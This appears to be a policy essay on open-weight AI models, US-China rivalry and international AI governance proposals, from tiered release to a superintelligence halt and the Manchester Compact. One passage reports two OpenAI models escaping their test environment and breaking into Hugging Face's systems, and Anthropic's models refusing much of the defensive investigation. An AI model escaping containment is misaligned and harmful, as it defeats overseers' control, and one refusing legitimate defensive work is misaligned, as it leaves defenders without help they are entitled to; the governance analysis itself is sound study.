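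Moonshot has weakened the legal case for treating weights as information. Interconnected observes that a hosting company that must sign a contract with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it, which Washington has well-established powers to forbid. Unlike a scientific journal, Moonshot also asks its richest users for a share of the revenue. K3's weights look more like the reactors supplied under Atoms for Peace than the papers presented at Geneva, except that the United States could require inspections of a reactor, while Moonshot cannot see what people do with the weights they download.

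### Why companies and states release models

The American case for openness is explicitly about national advantage. Brookings says the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI is policy that holds back domestic open-weight developers. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that the country whose models the world builds on will collect the profits and influence security and standards. According to Krige, the Atomic Energy Commission reasoned similarly about its isotopes, expecting American industry to gain most from openness. Amazon pitched Ergo, whose weights it released on 1 December 2026, as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

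Companies with a commercial interest in open models also support the same campaign. Nvidia, a leading signatory of the July letter, sells the chips that open models run on. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had also signed, although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic had not.

Chinese leaders speak more like internationalists. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", and China's proposal for a world AI organisation makes a similar appeal. Meinhardt and colleagues trace the policy to a 2017 plan that treated open source as a way to pool China's own strengths. Abroad, the government contrasts its openness with American export controls and promotes "equal rights to develop and use AI". Meinhardt and colleagues add that wide use of Chinese models on Chinese-hosted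 infrastructure would bring business and perhaps political influence.

DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct government support. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the Chinese government has helped mostly by creating favourable conditions, such as by funding research and training engineers. They also warn that it could reverse course after a serious accident.

Moonshot had its own reasons for publishing model weights. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted few users. Days after announcing K3, the company ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing weights lets a company like this use computers other firms have paid for. American restrictions on chip exports, which were meant to hold Chinese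 AI back, make this strategy more attractive and may have encouraged Chinese developers to give their models away.

### National releases, foreign users

Models released for national advantage can also affect other countries. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8%. By August 2026, Just Security put the Chinese share over the previous year at 41%. Singapore's national AI programme chose a model from the Chinese company Alibaba as the base for its own. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a downloaded model may serve many people or none, but people outside China clearly benefit from using models that Chinese firms released for national or commercial reasons.

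It is less clear whether they also gain independence. A government that runs a Chinese model on its own computers does not depend on anyone else for daily access. If it rents the same model through Huawei's cloud service, which Meinhardt and colleagues report is available in South Africa, it has exchanged one foreign supplier for another. Landay similarly objects that openness limited to downloads leaves power just as concentrated, but in a different country.

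The releases have shown little sign of improving relations between the two governments. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), one American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

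*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put the developers on its trade blacklist over the accusations. Anthropic had meanwhile made it harder for customers to extract its models' reasoning.

Under Merton's norms, findings belong to everyone, so a company that hides its methods has little standing to complain when others work them out. But discoverers also deserve credit under these norms, and a laboratory that secretly distils a rival's model gives none. If the accusations are right, some open releases have made public part of what American companies meant to keep secret.

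American and Chinese scientists are also working together less. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that papers with authors from both countries peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 by 2022. Joint work on advanced neural network applications fell by 54% over a decade, while joint work on genetic associations and epidemiology grew by 78%.

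Part of the explanation may be that China needs foreign partners less, since the share of its papers with a foreign co-author fell from over 35% in 2000 to under 18% in 2023. But that does not explain why the decline is so concentrated in strategically sensitive fields. American scientists' joint papers with the European Union rose by 21% between 2017 and 2024, so they did not withdraw from international collaboration in general.

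The boycott after 1918 cut scientists off from their German colleagues and those colleagues' journals. American and Chinese AI researchers can still read each other's papers and download many of each other's models, but fewer of them work together. The hope that science would bring peace depended on scientists getting to know one another, which downloading a model doesn't require.

### Safety, and rules between rivals

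Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed models with tiered release. A developer would first assess a model's risks and publish the weights only with credible evidence that it can control them. Access to more dangerous models would stay restricted. They concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open model, but deny that this shows open models are safe, since capabilities are rising and nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

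Brookings replies that open systems are "not inherently less secure". It accepts that they lack the guardrails of closed models, but argues that guardrails can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The company then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and made progress. The case is good evidence that defenders need capable models without strict guardrails. It provides little evidence of how often attackers benefit from the same freedom, and a tiered scheme could give such models to vetted defenders without publishing them.

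Under tiered release, one company can still publish a model that another considers too dangerous, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so caution in one country achieves little if developers elsewhere ignore it. The United States has not set a strict example. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government's voluntary review of new frontier models exempted American open-weight models, even though they cannot be recalled once released.

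Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China in June 2026 that the United States and China write shared rules for high-risk open models, starting with a technical working group. Both governments have something to lose from a disaster, and both sides have started testing models. An American agency has evaluated DeepSeek's models, and a think tank close to the Chinese government has assessed 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper think open weights suit cooperation between rivals that distrust each other unusually well, because researchers anywhere can inspect a published model without relying on the other side's word.

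That would help a great deal with catching violations, but only after the release. The Atomic Development Authority was supposed to hold the uranium itself, but no authority can take custody of a file that thousands of people have copied. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) therefore argues that controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A rule meant to prevent a dangerous release would have to apply before the developer uploads the weights, when foreign inspectors can see no more of the model than of a closed one.

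## A CERN for AI and international control of AI

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed public AI laboratory, named after the European particle physics centre in Geneva, that governments would own jointly. Part of its appeal is that these governments could inspect its unreleased models without needing a foreign company's permission. Some of the institutions now proposed under the name would keep their most valuable results secret, although the name suggests open research on shared machines.

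### How CERN works

Few European countries could afford a large particle accelerator alone. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, CERN's main function has been to provide such equipment for fundamental research at public expense. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), member states contribute according to national income, pay only for the programmes they join, and have one vote each in the governing Council. The Convention also bars staff from taking instructions from any government.

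The convention bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A less famous clause requires member states to help people and technical information move between them, but lets each state withhold anything it thinks would harm its own security. The promise of openness therefore covers the members' joint research but not the rest of their knowledge.

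The Soviet bloc had a counterpart to CERN at Dubna, north of Moscow. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) quotes its commitment that its results may be used only for peaceful purposes and for the benefit of all mankind. Each side in the Cold War could run an international laboratory with a peaceful charter, though mostly with its own allies.

American interests also influenced CERN, although the United States did not become a member. At a UNESCO meeting in Florence in 1950, Isidor Rabi, the physicist who later helped plan the 1955 Geneva conference, proposed a shared European laboratory. In Krige's account, Rabi and American officials wanted stronger science in Western Europe as part of the Cold War alliance. A laboratory limited to fundamental physics could also include West Germans without helping anyone build nuclear weapons.

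An AI laboratory could fairly easily copy CERN's way of sharing costs and its rule about staff. The rules on publication and military work are harder to copy. They suit CERN because a newly measured particle is of little immediate use to an army or a company, whereas a capable AI model is useful to both as soon as it is finished. If the laboratory published the weights, criminals and states that had paid nothing would get the same model as its members. A ban on military work would be hard to uphold, since a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's.

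A state that leaves CERN cannot take the accelerator with it, but a state that left an AI laboratory might take a copy of the model, or at least some engineers who knew how to build another.

### European plans

Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, complained that earlier proposals for a "CERN for AI" dealt only with the use of AI in science and academia. The European Commission's Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) roughly fits that description. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Reddel and Pataki work, wrote that RAISE could become the research hub of a larger institution if designed well. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* is harsher, calling for a single pan-European research centre modelled on CERN and finding the Commission's initiatives far short of that.

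The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (early 2025) describes the larger institution that the think tank has in mind. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, and should eventually be able to work on the most advanced systems in the world. Some of its programmes would fund universities and companies to do research in open collaboration, while in-house teams would handle work that needed tighter security. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later in a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology.

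Member states would share the costs and have the final say, as they do at CERN. But the laboratory would guard its model weights against theft, license its technology and rent out computing power, so it would only partly keep CERN's duty to publish. It would also work on Europe's cybersecurity, which is difficult to separate from military work.

The European Union is meanwhile funding separate parts of such an institution. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven large computing centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). These would supply computing power, but the think tank argues that European AI projects have also lacked money and concentrated talent.

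The nearest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will start in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding. If the think tank's estimate is roughly right, this is far too little to compete with the leading companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, may not see that as a problem. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports her saying in September that Europe can draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it, and describes this position as a major shift since 2025.

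All these plans call for European countries to cooperate with each other in order to compete with the rest of the world. The Future AI Lab is supposed to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, and the think tank argues for the laboratory it proposes partly on grounds of digital sovereignty. This is much the same as techno-nationalism, except that a group of countries is doing it together.

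### A single developer for the world

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would build advanced AI in a highly secure laboratory and share the benefits among its member states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The member states would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI, though companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks. The consortium is much closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 than to CERN, which never had such a monopoly, as American and Soviet physicists went on building their own accelerators.

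*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) calls such an arrangement an International Monopoly. The paper considers the alternatives first. Companies and professions cannot be relied on to police themselves when they gain a lot by breaking the rules. National standards can govern how people use AI, but they weaken when countries lower them to compete.

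Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach to powerful military technology, which combines a non-proliferation treaty, like the one for nuclear weapons, with norms for the technology's use. They doubt that it would work as well for AI. Limits on development, backed by inspection, would address more of the risks, but the problems of verifying compliance may have no technical solution. They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

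The remaining option is an international monopoly, which many scholars and officials preferred in the early nuclear age. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report offers a reason why monitoring might be easier. If only one body may train the strongest models, inspectors who find a large training run anywhere else don't have to work out its purpose.

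A monopoly would have to decide where to keep its models. Spreading copies among several countries, as the planners of 1946 intended to spread the Authority's plants, would give thieves more targets, but keeping them at a single site would give the host government an advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three international options is most feasible.

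### Halting development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states stop developing stronger AI, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody yet knows how to give such a system human values, and that a joint laboratory or a regulator would therefore not make building one safe.

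Their draft agreement, from November 2025, measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform. States would ban new runs above a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than developers had already used to train the leading models of the time. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

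To enforce the limits, states would have to find the specialised chips that developers train models on. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips, so the agreement would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

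An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, by the proposal's estimate. If the two countries paused together without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore put pressure on states that stayed out, beginning with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, its members could take stronger measures to disrupt an AI project.

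The internationalists Zaidi describes wanted an international body to use the machines they feared, whereas Scher and colleagues want nobody to have superintelligence for now. They leave enforcement to states, mainly two of them. Still, their coalition partly resembles David Davies's world police, which was supposed to be stronger than any country outside it.

The halt could also be temporary. The conditions for ending it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI to act as people intend) and a globally monitored project to develop AI. Such a project would be much like the Multinational AGI Consortium, so the two proposals may differ more on when to build advanced AI than on who should build it.

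### Shanghai and Manchester

Governments have preferred looser arrangements. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Iran, Viet Nam and others signed on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

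Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that the organisation had 38 founding members by 9 November and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Beijing wants the organisation to focus on practical cooperation and training for poorer countries. The RCC, a body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. These functions would not allow it to inspect or restrict anyone's models.

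The organisation's appeal is easy to understand. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations study which found that the rich G7 countries belonged to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman writes that many developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about missing out on it.

Britain is more concerned with losing control. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers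 manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The announcement includes no penalties and no new international body. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law. It is therefore asking other governments to accept safeguards that it has not yet written into dedicated legislation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which is a good reason to negotiate there.

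The proposals differ most in who would control the strongest models.

| Proposal | What members share | Who holds the strongest models | Who enforces the rules | Which states belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | Costs, computing power and some research | The laboratory holds its own, and companies keep theirs | Member states, within the laboratory only | EU and EEA countries and trusted partners |
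| Multinational AGI Consortium | The benefits of one laboratory's work | The consortium alone | Member states, by banning all other advanced development | States that sign |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Monitoring of chips and research | Present owners keep existing models, and nobody trains stronger ones | A coalition under the United States and China | As many as possible |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Standards, open-source software and training | Companies and states, as now | Nobody, on its announced functions | 38 founders, including China and Russia |
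| Manchester Compact | Information about risks and incidents | Companies and states, as now | Undecided, though independent experts would check developers | G20 members, if they agree |

### Chesterman's objections and the case for chips

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, reviews Zaidi's book and connects it to AI. He sees technological internationalism surviving, "at least among a certain class of intellectuals", in proposals to put AI under some form of supervision by global experts. He argued for an international AI agency himself in 2021.

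Zaidi's comparison fits some proposals better than others. Many advocates of an AI agency have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants that states continue to own. This more modest kind of oversight survived the failure of the Baruch Plan. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which would take the technology out of national and private hands, is much closer to the plans Zaidi describes.

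Chesterman first objects that AI is harder to contain than atomic energy. Nuclear technology consists of well-defined techniques and needs particular materials, which only some countries have. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI is a loose term for many applications, and he expects AI weapons to be neither expensive to build nor hard to hide.

This is true of AI in general, but advocates of control mostly want to limit the training of the strongest models. Scher and colleagues point out that this takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could record new chips as they leave the factory and look for existing ones through company reports, power consumption and surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether somebody was training a new model or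 only running an old one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this monitoring.

Controlling chips is therefore a fairly good substitute for controlling uranium, though a less durable one. New research does not increase the number of bombs that a tonne of uranium ore yields, but better algorithms let the same number of chips train a better model. This is why the draft agreement has to restrict research, which is its most intrusive provision and probably the hardest to verify. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but warned that further progress in AI would weaken it.

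Chesterman also doubts that states want an agency. The UN Secretary-General welcomed the idea in 2023, but in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members did not mention an agency and asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's work on AI. The Shanghai organisation and the British plan are evidence that governments have since become keener on international AI bodies and agreements. But neither would give an international body power over the strongest models, so his judgment on this point still stands.

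His last objection is that companies hold the technology, which Zaidi and Dafoe also identify as a difference from the atomic case. Industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's index tracked in 2022. International organisations are often unwilling to let companies take part directly, and the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, merely encouraged companies to obey the law. Burnham had to ask the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research.

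Private ownership of data centres complicates negotiation and gives companies a strong reason to lobby against any limit, but governments can still regulate the chips, buildings and electricity that companies need. A treaty could bind states and leave each to control the companies on its territory, as the draft superintelligence agreement would.

The lack of political will is harder to answer, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have that will. They have published draft treaty text and a plan for introducing the restrictions in stages, so that governments have something to negotiate from if they change their minds.
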